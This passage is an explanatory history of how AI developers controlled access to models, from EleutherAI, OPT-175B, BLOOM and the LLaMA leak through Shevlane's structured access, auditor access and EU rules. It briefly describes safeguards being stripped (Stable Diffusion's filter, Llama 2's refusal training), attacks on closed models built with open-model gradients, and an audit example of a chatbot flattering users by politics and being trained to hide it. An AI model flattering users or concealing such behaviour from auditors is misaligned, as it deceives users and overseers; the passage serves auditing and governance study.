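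EleutherAI offered no measurement to support the 99% figure, and its own progress partly undermines the claim. Well-funded companies did build models of GPT-3's size, but in early 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper was published, EleutherAI had reached only about a ninth of that size. Withholding the weights therefore still made a difference to people without much money, including any malicious ones. EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues stressed that their case depended on the circumstances, including that the leading laboratories already had stronger models and would gain little from theirs.

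With OPT-175B, Meta tried to take a position between EleutherAI's and OpenAI's. Meta argued in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that paid APIs let the public interact with a model but did not let researchers find out how and why it worked. In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues published the smaller versions, the training code and a logbook of what had gone wrong in training. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could request the largest version. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists its licence as non-commercial.

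In Zhang and colleagues' tests on standard tasks, with no examples given to the models, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. It was considerably better at recognising hate speech, but the researchers could not tell how much of that gap came from the models themselves, because OpenAI might have added safety mechanisms to the API that changed GPT-3's answers. Outsiders had no way to check.

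Meta received far more requests for the full model than it could approve. By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities (Meta, 2022). Vetting gave hundreds of groups access to the full model, which no API offered, but most applicants still lacked it after almost three months.

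BLOOM used a licence instead of vetting users. Anyone could download the model under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which bans uses such as giving medical advice, spreading falsehoods to harm people and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. BigScience, the international project that built BLOOM, consisted of volunteers and people whose employers had agreed to let them take part. According to the model card in *Stronger Together* (2023), BLOOM can write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The contributors listed under broader impacts in *BLOOM* (2022) include Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2, and Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on it.

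The banned uses resemble those in OpenAI's policies, but BigScience could not see what people did with their copies. It could act, in court if necessary, only when it happened to hear of a violation. Such a licence may influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous spammer.

**Stable Diffusion** brought the same contest to images. OpenAI had given 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in March 2022, and added 1,000 people a week from April, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Stability AI also began with limited access, but this ended early when the weights leaked, and the official public release followed on 22 August. The licence was similar to BLOOM's. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, and users could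 switch off its filter for sexual images by editing the code. In September OpenAI removed DALL·E 2's waiting list. It had been adding users all year, so competition may not have been the only reason. But by then a waiting list could do little to keep image generation away from people who wanted to misuse it.

Meta's experiment with vetting ended with LLaMA. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and again offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Few people could have run OPT-175B even with a copy, but LLaMA's smaller versions needed far less hardware. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. By mid-March, programmers were running the smallest version on laptops.

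After the leak, Meta's licence still restricted the use of LLaMA, but only for companies and developers willing to obey it. In April 2023, the volunteers behind Open Assistant, a free alternative to ChatGPT, published a version based on LLaMA that others could not use commercially. *Transformer models* records that they also made a version without this restriction, based on a different model.

**Llama 2** followed on 18 July 2023. Meta let almost anyone download it and build commercial products with it if they accepted a list of prohibited uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a condition that applied only to a few of Meta's largest competitors and had no obvious connection to safety. Meta also published versions trained to refuse harmful requests, but Lermen and colleagues showed that this training could be removed cheaply.

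Of the intermediate approaches these developers tried, only the hosted API gave them lasting control. Vetting researchers before sending them the weights worked until one recipient passed the weights on, and licences depended on people choosing to comply.

### Was safety a cover for commerce?

EleutherAI's remark about security theatre was one version of a common objection, that companies kept their models closed to make money and talked about safety to make this look responsible. OpenAI openly gave revenue as its first reason. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* also notes that laboratories may withhold models to keep a competitive edge. The critics doubted that concern about misuse had any real influence.

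Much of OpenAI's conduct is consistent with either motive, because an API both protects revenue and limits misuse. Decisions where the two motives would have led to different results are better evidence. A company that cares about misuse would sometimes accept a loss to prevent it, while one that cares only about revenue would likely keep a model closed even after most of the danger of publishing it had passed.

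OpenAI turned away business. GPT-3 was already in more than 300 applications by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, but OpenAI kept its waiting list until November. Bakz Awan, who made videos about GPT-3, told Voicebot in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that OpenAI had deliberately limited its own growth and deserved credit for it. OpenAI also refused paying customers in politics and adult entertainment and risked losing AI Dungeon.

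But some of this has commercial explanations. OpenAI may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone in 2020, and a scandal over child abuse or racist chatbots would have hurt sales. Some safety measures also improved the product. OpenAI found that developers strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions, and that rate limits meant to stop spam also helped customers control their spending. The costs are therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI cared about preventing misuse for its own sake.

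The evidence on the weights favours the critics. In 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after other developers had released larger models, when withholding it could no longer prevent much misuse. By July 2022 GPT-3 was in a similar position, since researchers could get access to OPT-175B and anyone could download BLOOM. But OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, and it released no further language model's weights until August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because BLOOM was hard to run and OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-3 were better than the original. Still, after 2022 the risk of misuse gave OpenAI little reason to keep the original closed, whereas its commercial value did give it a reason.

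It is harder to tell why OpenAI relaxed its rules when it did. OpenAI said it ended the waiting list because its safeguards had improved, and it had built filters and gained experience. But AI21 had opened a competing API three months earlier, so competition may also have influenced the timing. Detailed figures on misuse before and after each change would help show whether it was justified on safety grounds. In March 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share such statistics, but the only total it gave was "hundreds of actors".

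The record suggests that OpenAI had mixed motives. Commercial interest is enough to explain why it kept the weights and licensed them only to Microsoft, but not fully why it carried out detailed reviews and banned particular uses, which took staff time and drove away some customers.

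## Structured access: Toby Shevlane's 2022 case for controlled use

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API largely for commercial reasons. Shevlane, then writing a doctoral dissertation in law at Oxford, thought the company had almost accidentally found a better way to control a model's risks than anything researchers had tried before. He set out the general method, structured access, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*, which he put online in January 2022 and revised that April. He describes its aim as keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones.

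Since GPT-2, the debate among AI researchers had been about "publication norms", meaning which papers, code and weights a laboratory should make public. Shevlane considered this question important but thought there were limits to what controlling the flow of information could achieve.

### Information and tools

A trained model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can store, copy and send to each other. When a suitable computer runs that file, the model can write a poem or sort people into groups. A developer that publishes the weights shares the model as information, while one that offers an API lets people use it as a tool without having the file.

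The distinction matters because the same model has good and bad uses. Some information is easy to divide into a safe part and a sensitive part. In his dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023), Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which lets the police learn whether a bag contains drugs without learning what else is in it. Models do not usually divide like this. A model that can write a polite business email can also write a fraudulent one, so a developer can't publish one ability and hold back the other. Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough only for good purposes, because anyone with enough of the model to use it at all can use it for anything.

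Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft built on GPT-2 and trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, and separate code, called the decoder, uses them to choose each word. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) released the weights and training code but not their decoder, because the chatbot was occasionally offensive even though they had filtered the Reddit data. Users could get no text from the model until they had a decoder, which then gave them all of its output, including the offensive part.

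Decoders are also easy to write. By 6 January 2020, about two months after the release, Microsoft listed several by outsiders on the project's page, and Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019) page links to one that is ten lines long. Shevlane grants that people willing to look for a decoder may have been more responsible than average, but he considers this a very imprecise way to select users. Microsoft also ran an invitation-only demonstration of the chatbot with controls on toxic output. This was close to what Shevlane recommends, but the controls did not apply to copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

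Information is also easy to pass on and hard to take back, so nobody can recall a model once it has been published. Shevlane therefore wanted developers to ask who should be able to do what with a model, and to treat publishing the files as only one option.

### Why GPT-2 was selective disclosure

Shevlane classes the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure because OpenAI chose what to publish and when, but had no control over how people used it afterwards. Anyone who downloaded one of the smaller models could use it for spam or research. The release of DialoGPT was similar, except that its developers withheld a decoder rather than larger models.

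OpenAI had hoped to learn from each stage before starting the next, but Shevlane argues that watching a small model gives only limited warning about a large one. People can misuse the large model in ways that they can't misuse the small one, since otherwise there would be no reason to delay it. Each stage is also irreversible. He relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people understand the effects of a technology, it is too late to change them. With an API, the developer can offer its largest model at once, watch what people do with it, and narrow the permitted uses later.

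This is an advantage, but Shevlane notes two limits. A company that bans a use it previously allowed will disrupt paying customers' businesses, so it has a reason not to impose the ban. Some effects, such as unemployment, take years to appear and would not show up in an API's logs.

He also noticed that the kind of control a developer has influences which risks it considers. With GPT-2, OpenAI could decide only whether to release a bigger model, and it mostly discussed fake text spreading online. Its rules for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information, and classifying people by characteristics such as race. GPT-2 could probably have done many of these things too, but OpenAI had not treated them as risks. Shevlane acknowledged other possible explanations: GPT-3 was more capable, and OpenAI had had longer to think.

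### Use controls, and controls on modification and reproduction

A structured access scheme needs two kinds of control. **Use controls** limit what people do with the system as it stands, including who may use it, how much and for what purpose. They can be built into the software, like filters and request limits, or they can be procedures, like requiring customers to describe an application and wait for approval. **Modification and reproduction controls** stop people from escaping these limits by altering the system, copying it, or learning enough about it to build their own.

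Limits on use and limits on modifying or copying a system don't work well without each other. If users can modify the system, they can remove its filters, as people did with Stable Diffusion by editing a few lines of code. Without limits on use, a spammer can generate spam on the developer's servers, even if the model can't be modified or copied.

Shevlane's worked example is the mathematics-only chatbot described earlier, which relies on sample exchanges placed before each user's question. This text is a use control in software, and OpenAI's approval of the application is one in procedure. The text works as a restriction only because of who can change it:

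- The chatbot's users never see the text and have no means of deleting it.
- The developer who built the chatbot could delete it, but every request goes through OpenAI, which can check automatically that the approved text is still there.
- If that developer had a copy of GPT-3, they could delete the text without OpenAI knowing, or give the whole model to someone else.

Sample exchanges make the chatbot more likely to refuse but don't guarantee that it will, so a persistent user might still get it to discuss politics.

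Shevlane acknowledges that the second family can't stop some information from leaking out through ordinary use. Distillation, for example, needs only a large collection of a model's answers. A developer can slow this by limiting requests and forbid it in the terms of use, but it can't give useful answers without letting people learn something from them.

Monitoring has limits too. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, so OpenAI needed software to do most of the checking. In an online discussion of Shevlane's summary of the chapter, one reader objected that thorough monitoring could take a lot of work and that people with a forbidden purpose would hide it. Someone replied that much of the work could be automated, but conceded that users' questions and the model's answers would not always reveal misuse. A phishing email, for example, may look exactly like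 a genuine reminder from a bank.

### Why Shevlane prefers the cloud

A developer can also build use controls into software that runs on the user's own machine. Amazon once used its software on customers' Kindle e-readers to delete copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* that it had no right to sell. But customers can strip the copy protection from an e-book and save the file where Amazon can't reach it. People who have an AI model on their own computer can likewise attack its controls, for as long as they like and without anybody noticing.

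For this reason, Shevlane thinks structured access works best through cloud services, where users can't tamper with the model. But users then have to send their data to the developer and depend on it to keep the service running, which both the players and the makers of AI Dungeon came to resent.

Shevlane's dissertation also gives a technical reason why structured access had become practical by 2022. Developers who built applications on earlier models usually had to fine-tune them, so they needed their own copies. GPT-3 could often take on a new task from a written instruction or a few examples, and OpenAI added fine-tuning to its API in December 2021 for customers who wanted it. Fewer people therefore had a legitimate need for the weights, although researchers studying the model's internals still did.

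### What Shevlane wanted next

Shevlane regarded the GPT-3 API as an early and incomplete example of structured access. In his blog post, he proposed that researchers should get deeper access than customers. They might submit code to run on the model and receive only the results, or study saved versions from earlier in its training. He called for research into how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose without letting an attacker steal the model.

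He also wanted a shared hosting service, which he called a "GitHub for structured access". GitHub makes it easy for anyone to publish code, but a university group that trains a risky model can't easily build an API, vet users and monitor them. If a third party did this for many groups, those groups would no longer have to choose between publishing a model and keeping it to themselves. He suggested other ways to get laboratories to adopt the approach in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote as ts. These included ready-made software and a conference track for papers that offer access to a model and don't have to report a scientific finding.

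OpenAI alone decided which GPT-3 applications to permit. In his third proposal, Shevlane suggested that a trusted and neutral third party could take over these decisions, and that governments could eventually ban certain applications and require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

Shevlane expected AI laws to work better with APIs than with published weights. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, put duties on the "provider" that places an AI system on the market. If a research group published a language model and a company fine-tuned it for a high-risk use, the company would be the provider. The draft put no duty on the research group because it was not offering a service, even though it had chosen most of the training data. If the group kept the model behind an API, it could give access only to other researchers, or allow commercial uses and accept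 the legal duties. A regulator could also check one API more easily than search the whole market for forbidden applications.

### Does structured access centralise power?

Critics said that the API put too much power in OpenAI's hands. Shevlane agrees that structured access gives the developer power, since it works by letting the developer control what other people do with the model. But he argues that publishing the weights would not give that power to the public.

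Shevlane draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between being free to do something and having the power to change the rules that apply to others. Someone who downloads a model becomes free to use it but gains no power over how a company, a police force or a fraudster uses the same model. Similarly, in Shevlane's example, people who can buy handcuffs from a shop get no say in when the police may use theirs. AI researchers often call wider access "democratisation". Shevlane argues that if democracy means people deciding important questions together, publishing a model's weights makes it harder, because nobody can enforce a collective decision about a model that anyone can run.

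Later work supports part of this argument. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. They warn that these goals can conflict and that better access does not by itself achieve the others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) finds that publishing a model gives outside developers more influence over how people apply it, but does less to spread influence over the next generation of models, which still depends on computing power, data and talent held by a few large laboratories. Publishing a model can even strengthen its original developer, which can absorb others' improvements and hire the people who made them.

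But Shevlane's reply has several weaknesses. He compares a power the developer has now with democratic control that may come later. He admits in the dissertation that democratic oversight of APIs did not yet exist, and he limits the argument to democratic countries. An API gives a government something to regulate, but until a government does so, the company writes the rules, decides who has broken them and hears any appeal. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that small companies should not be making such decisions but had to in the absence of decent regulation.

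The freedom to use a model also limits the power of whoever makes the rules, so the two are less separate than the reply implies. Taking away users' freedom to leave a provider makes a bad rule-maker more dangerous, even if it makes a good one more effective. With his own copy of GPT-3, Jason Rohrer could have kept his chatbot site running after OpenAI objected to it. Brooks (2025) warns in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* of a "digital feudalism" in which people can't properly inspect, adapt or control the services they rely on.

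An API also doesn't restrain everyone equally. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* points out that open models often empower those who are already powerful, such as law enforcement agencies. But fast.ai's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that powerful groups can train their own models or steal existing ones, so restrictions fall mainly on everybody else. A government that controls access to an API can also abuse that control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work with the best models.

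Shevlane is right that giving people a technology does not give them a vote on how it is used. This is a good answer to people who think open release is democratic in itself, but a weaker one to people who mainly fear the company that controls access. They can agree that having a technology is different from having a vote on its use, and still prefer the freedom that open release gives them now.

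### The assumption that nothing comparable is free

Shevlane's case for structured access depends on nobody soon publishing a model about as good as the one behind the API, a condition the chapter leaves largely unexamined. If somebody does, a spammer whom OpenAI turns away can download that model instead. The condition seemed reasonable at the time. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* predicted that the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community would probably remain large, because training took so much data and computing power.

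Shevlane examined the condition more closely in his dissertation, for which he interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He calls the developer's protection a "compute moat". When training a model costs more than most groups can afford, the few that can afford it can decide how others use it. They don't need a monopoly as long as they all follow similar rules, as Cohere and AI21 did. But one interviewee described the moat around GPT-3 as "tiny" and thought it would last a year at best. Another, who worked on the API, worried that an open rival would undercut OpenAI's restrictions, particularly among the least ethical users.

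EleutherAI's experience shows how much OpenAI's control over models like GPT-3 depended on circumstances. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building a model of GPT-3's size, because Google could not lend it enough computing power. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the chips if EleutherAI would test them, and agreed that the group could give the finished model away. In April 2021 a global chip shortage was delaying deliveries and holding up the work, which helped prolong OpenAI's control.

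The dissertation concludes that a laboratory can decide how people may use a new model only temporarily, and that independent groups start trying to reproduce the model as soon as the laboratory announces it. An API also doesn't stop the ideas behind a model from spreading. OpenAI had published research showing that larger models trained on more data performed predictably better, and groups in several countries, including China, were already building models like GPT-3.

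Meta began sharing OPT-175B with researchers in May 2022, a month after Shevlane revised his chapter, and by July anyone could download BLOOM for free. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as "rapidly closing the performance gap" with closed ones.

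## Research access: the case for letting outsiders see more than an API shows

A developer that keeps a model's weights private also decides how closely anyone else can examine the model. In 2022, outside researchers usually got only the API that customers used. This was a problem for people who favoured restricted access, because they also wanted outsiders to check whether powerful models were safe.

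Some of them therefore began to ask for deeper access for researchers, such as the special logins Shevlane had suggested. Markus Anderljung, the first author of a 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models, also led *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), which lists what outside examiners need, such as the ability to fine-tune a model and to study its "base" version, from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A developer can offer both through an API without handing over the weights.

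### What researchers were missing in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access each kind of safety research requires. They reviewed 66 papers, interviewed 12 researchers and sorted access into five kinds. In the table below, activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing an input. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect the result.

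| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Research that relies on it | What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and read the answers; sometimes see how likely the model thought each word was | Most tests of what models can do | Prompts and answers from all three; probabilities only from OpenAI, for the five likeliest next word fragments |
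| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Making models safer and more honest; testing resistance to attack | Only OpenAI, in a basic form and for older models |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations and gradients | Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour | Nothing |
| Modifying | Change weights or activations and watch the effect | Interpretability | Nothing |
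| Background | Learn about the training data and methods; compare related models | Explaining why a model behaves as it does | Several model sizes from OpenAI and Anthropic; little else |

Academics mostly worked around these limits by studying open models. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models and five used an API, while company researchers mainly studied models they had built. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone.

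A count of published papers omits research that nobody could do, so the interviews are more revealing. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined which projects they took on. The best open models of the time were often too weak to replace closed ones. One interviewee wanted to know how models keep track of what "x" and "y" stand for in a conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but open models struggled, so there was little to investigate in them.

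Missing information also led to mistakes. One author explained a model's odd behaviour as an effect of training on human ratings, but learned after publishing that the developer had not trained the model that way.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build "research APIs". These would show word probabilities, allow fine-tuning, give more information about each model, keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment, and offer families of models that differ in only one respect. The most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

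The proposal left out weights and activations because interpretability methods were immature and someone who sees enough activations can roughly reconstruct the weights. It would therefore have helped people who test a model's behaviour much more than people who study the causes of that behaviour. Confidentiality may also prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on secret information about a model.

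### The case against judging a model by its outputs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, asked for considerably more. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked almost entirely from prompts and answers. The paper distinguishes four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs.
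- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as word probabilities or selected activations.
- **White-box:** the auditor can read everything inside the model and fine-tune it.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees how the developer made and tested the model, including training data, code and internal test results.

White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail, because auditors can use gradients to choose which changes to try next. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Keeping the weights private did not stop attackers from using this method, but it meant that honest auditors also had to work through open models instead of using the closed models' own gradients.

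Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data, can reveal the source of problems that testing the model would not trace. Researchers searched public training datasets that were in wide use and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had missed. Nobody outside a company can search its private datasets in this way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system people actually use, and the method works whatever is inside the model. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees likewise thought that outputs alone still allowed plenty of useful testing. Setting black-box access as the minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum need not be enough for every purpose. They also recommend that auditors disclose what access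 they had. Disclosure places almost no burden on a developer, and without it a reader can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

### Testing for a hidden behaviour

Casper and colleagues compare outputs with activations using the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please the user, giving conservatives one view of a policy and liberals another. The same example applies to fine-tuning.

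An auditor who sees only the chatbot's outputs can ask it the same questions while posing as users with different politics. A clear difference in the answers proves that the behaviour exists, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If the chatbot does this in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

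With access to the model's activations, its internal numbers, the auditor can train a simple program called a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so has nothing to base the flattery on. This is stronger evidence than answers that show no flattery, although a simple probe may miss information stored in a complicated way. If the probe succeeds, the model has the information but may not use it. An auditor who can also modify activations can change the relevant ones and see whether the answers change.

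Fine-tuning can also help an auditor check whether the developer noticed the flattery and trained the model to hide it. The auditor trains a copy on a few flattering answers. If the habit comes back quickly, the earlier training probably suppressed it without removing it, and a customer with fine-tuning access could bring it back too. But fine-tuning can also teach a model a new habit, so the auditor needs to repeat the experiment on a similar model that never flattered users. This is one reason researchers ask for access to model families.

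### How to give deep access without giving away the model

Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to protect the weights during a white-box audit. First, auditors can use an API to run almost any analysis on the developer's servers without copying the model. They could, for instance, write their tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one. Second, a developer can invite auditors to work in a secure room at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Third, contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

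They argue that these measures could make auditors about as safe as a company's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire. They concede that nobody has yet designed an API that is flexible, comprehensive and secure, and that a company may have less leverage over auditors than over its staff. The secure room avoids the API problem but is expensive and suits only a few auditors at a time.

### Legal protection for testers

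Researchers risk legal action or account suspension even when they use only the ordinary API. To check whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and the company's monitoring system may flag the request as misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that companies' terms of service and enforcement discouraged good-faith testing. They asked the main developers to promise a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not take legal action against public-interest safety research, and a technical one, under which it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

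NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* describes similar risks, including claims for breach of contract or copyright, and reports that several respondents to its consultation also wanted a safe harbour. The technical promise is harder to keep than the legal one because a fraudster can claim to be a researcher. Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as one, and a company that decides this itself could exclude its critics.

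In February 2025, Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the safe harbour paper, returned to the subject with colleagues in a Stanford policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Strict access rules still limited where and how independent researchers could run meaningful tests. In 2026, lists of recommended contract terms for evaluators still included safe harbour clauses.

### Who gets access, and to what

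Academic and independent researchers can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program or Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program for subsidised or free use of the API, in Anthropic's case for work on safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend). A PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough tests for statistically sound results could be expensive, so this support matters. But the credits only pay for more prompts and answers and do not give researchers access to the model's internals.

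The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers deeper access to large open-weight models, but not to closed ones. It runs the models on shared computers, and researchers send it code that reads or changes activations while a model runs. Casper and colleagues wanted much the same interface for closed models, and David Bau, who leads the Fabric project, was one of their co-authors.

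Government institutes test some closed models by agreement with developers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and since 2025 it has concentrated on national security. In June 2026 an executive order added a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview models before all other users.

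Private evaluators work with developers that choose to give them access. They include METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. Outside access to unreleased models varies by company, from fairly open to almost none.

Security researchers can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users models that refuse fewer requests. Hurel and colleagues note that the program does not cover other kinds of evaluation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some security researchers in such schemes are unsure what kind of access they have received.

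### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity. Their matrix compares kinds of access with the security risks each creates. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

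| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and see outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

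Even black-box access allows distillation and attacks on the safeguards, but an ordinary customer account allows both too, so a developer gains little by denying evaluators that access. Interpretability researchers most need to read the model's internals, and allowing this gives the developer a serious reason to worry about theft.

The matrix leads to more specific precautions than a choice between openness and secrecy would. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, secure computing environments from which nobody can export the weights, background checks, and rules for reporting a leak. They make developers responsible for the technical measures and both sides responsible for most of the rest.

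The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of the incidents cited to support them did not involve evaluators. The leak of Meta's LLaMA did involve outside researchers, but Meta had sent them the weights, which secure access is meant to avoid. The matrix also rates only the risks of giving access and does not score the dangers an evaluator might discover. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators get, although the paper argues for making deeper access workable.

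### "Appropriate access" in the EU Code of Practice

European rules come closest to requiring such access. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

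In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what this means in practice. One company could offer a week of API access and another a month of access to the model's activations, and both could call it appropriate.

To show such differences, Charnock and colleagues separately describe access to the model, information about it and the time evaluators are given. They also define three levels of access, which Hurel and colleagues adopt. At the first level, evaluators see outputs and basic documents. The second adds features such as word probabilities and fine-tuning, and the third opens the whole model and its development records. These labels would make evaluations easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide which level each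 test needs.

The EU's AI Office could settle this in individual cases. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator, but experts it appoints would have a legal way to get access to a closed model, which evaluators working by invitation do not have.

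### How far practice has moved since 2022

Governments and a few specialist evaluators now have a recognised role in testing closed models, sometimes before release, whereas in 2022 they had almost none. Signatories of the EU Code have also accepted in principle that outsiders may need to see a model's internals, a form of access that even Bucknall and Trager thought too sensitive to recommend.

Most researchers have gained much less. They can get help with API bills, but developers still do not routinely offer the deeper access that Shevlane proposed or let an independent board decide who qualifies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) asked companies to publish, within about a year, clear criteria for granting and withdrawing access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found that companies were still making these decisions case by case. Charnock and colleagues report that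 even invited evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

Companies limit access partly for security, but they also have less respectable reasons. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which may damage a company's reputation and create legal liability. A company that allows an audit when the law doesn't require one takes on these risks itself, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

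The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of another possible gap, in which employees of AI companies increasingly have much better models than outsiders do. Outside safety researchers would then be unable to study the strongest models or use them in their own research.

Since 2023, better open-weight models have probably helped outside researchers more than research APIs have. Researchers who once found open models too weak to be worth studying can now examine the internals of models only months behind the best closed ones. But what they learn may not hold for a closed model with different training, so checking that model for anything hidden still requires its developer's cooperation or a regulator's order.

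## Restriction as the default: policy proposals for the most capable models, 2023 to 2025

Staged release and structured access began as voluntary choices by companies. OpenAI could keep GPT-3 behind an API, but nothing stopped Meta from sending the weights of a similar model to hundreds of research groups. In 2023, the year LLaMA leaked, several groups of researchers proposed that governments require restrictions on the most capable models, or at least on those that proved dangerous. By the end of 2025, the US government, California and the European Union had all considered rules of this kind, but none had made controlled access the legal default.

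### Why voluntary restraint seemed inadequate

The most detailed proposal came in July 2023 from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. They thought three features of these models made them hard to regulate:

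- **Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.** Models improve fairly predictably overall as developers use more computing power, but a particular skill can improve suddenly. Users also discover new abilities after release.
- **Safeguards are unreliable.** People keep finding ways around them, and the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it.
- **Models spread.** Some leak, as LLaMA had. Others are copied: it took around two years for other groups to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

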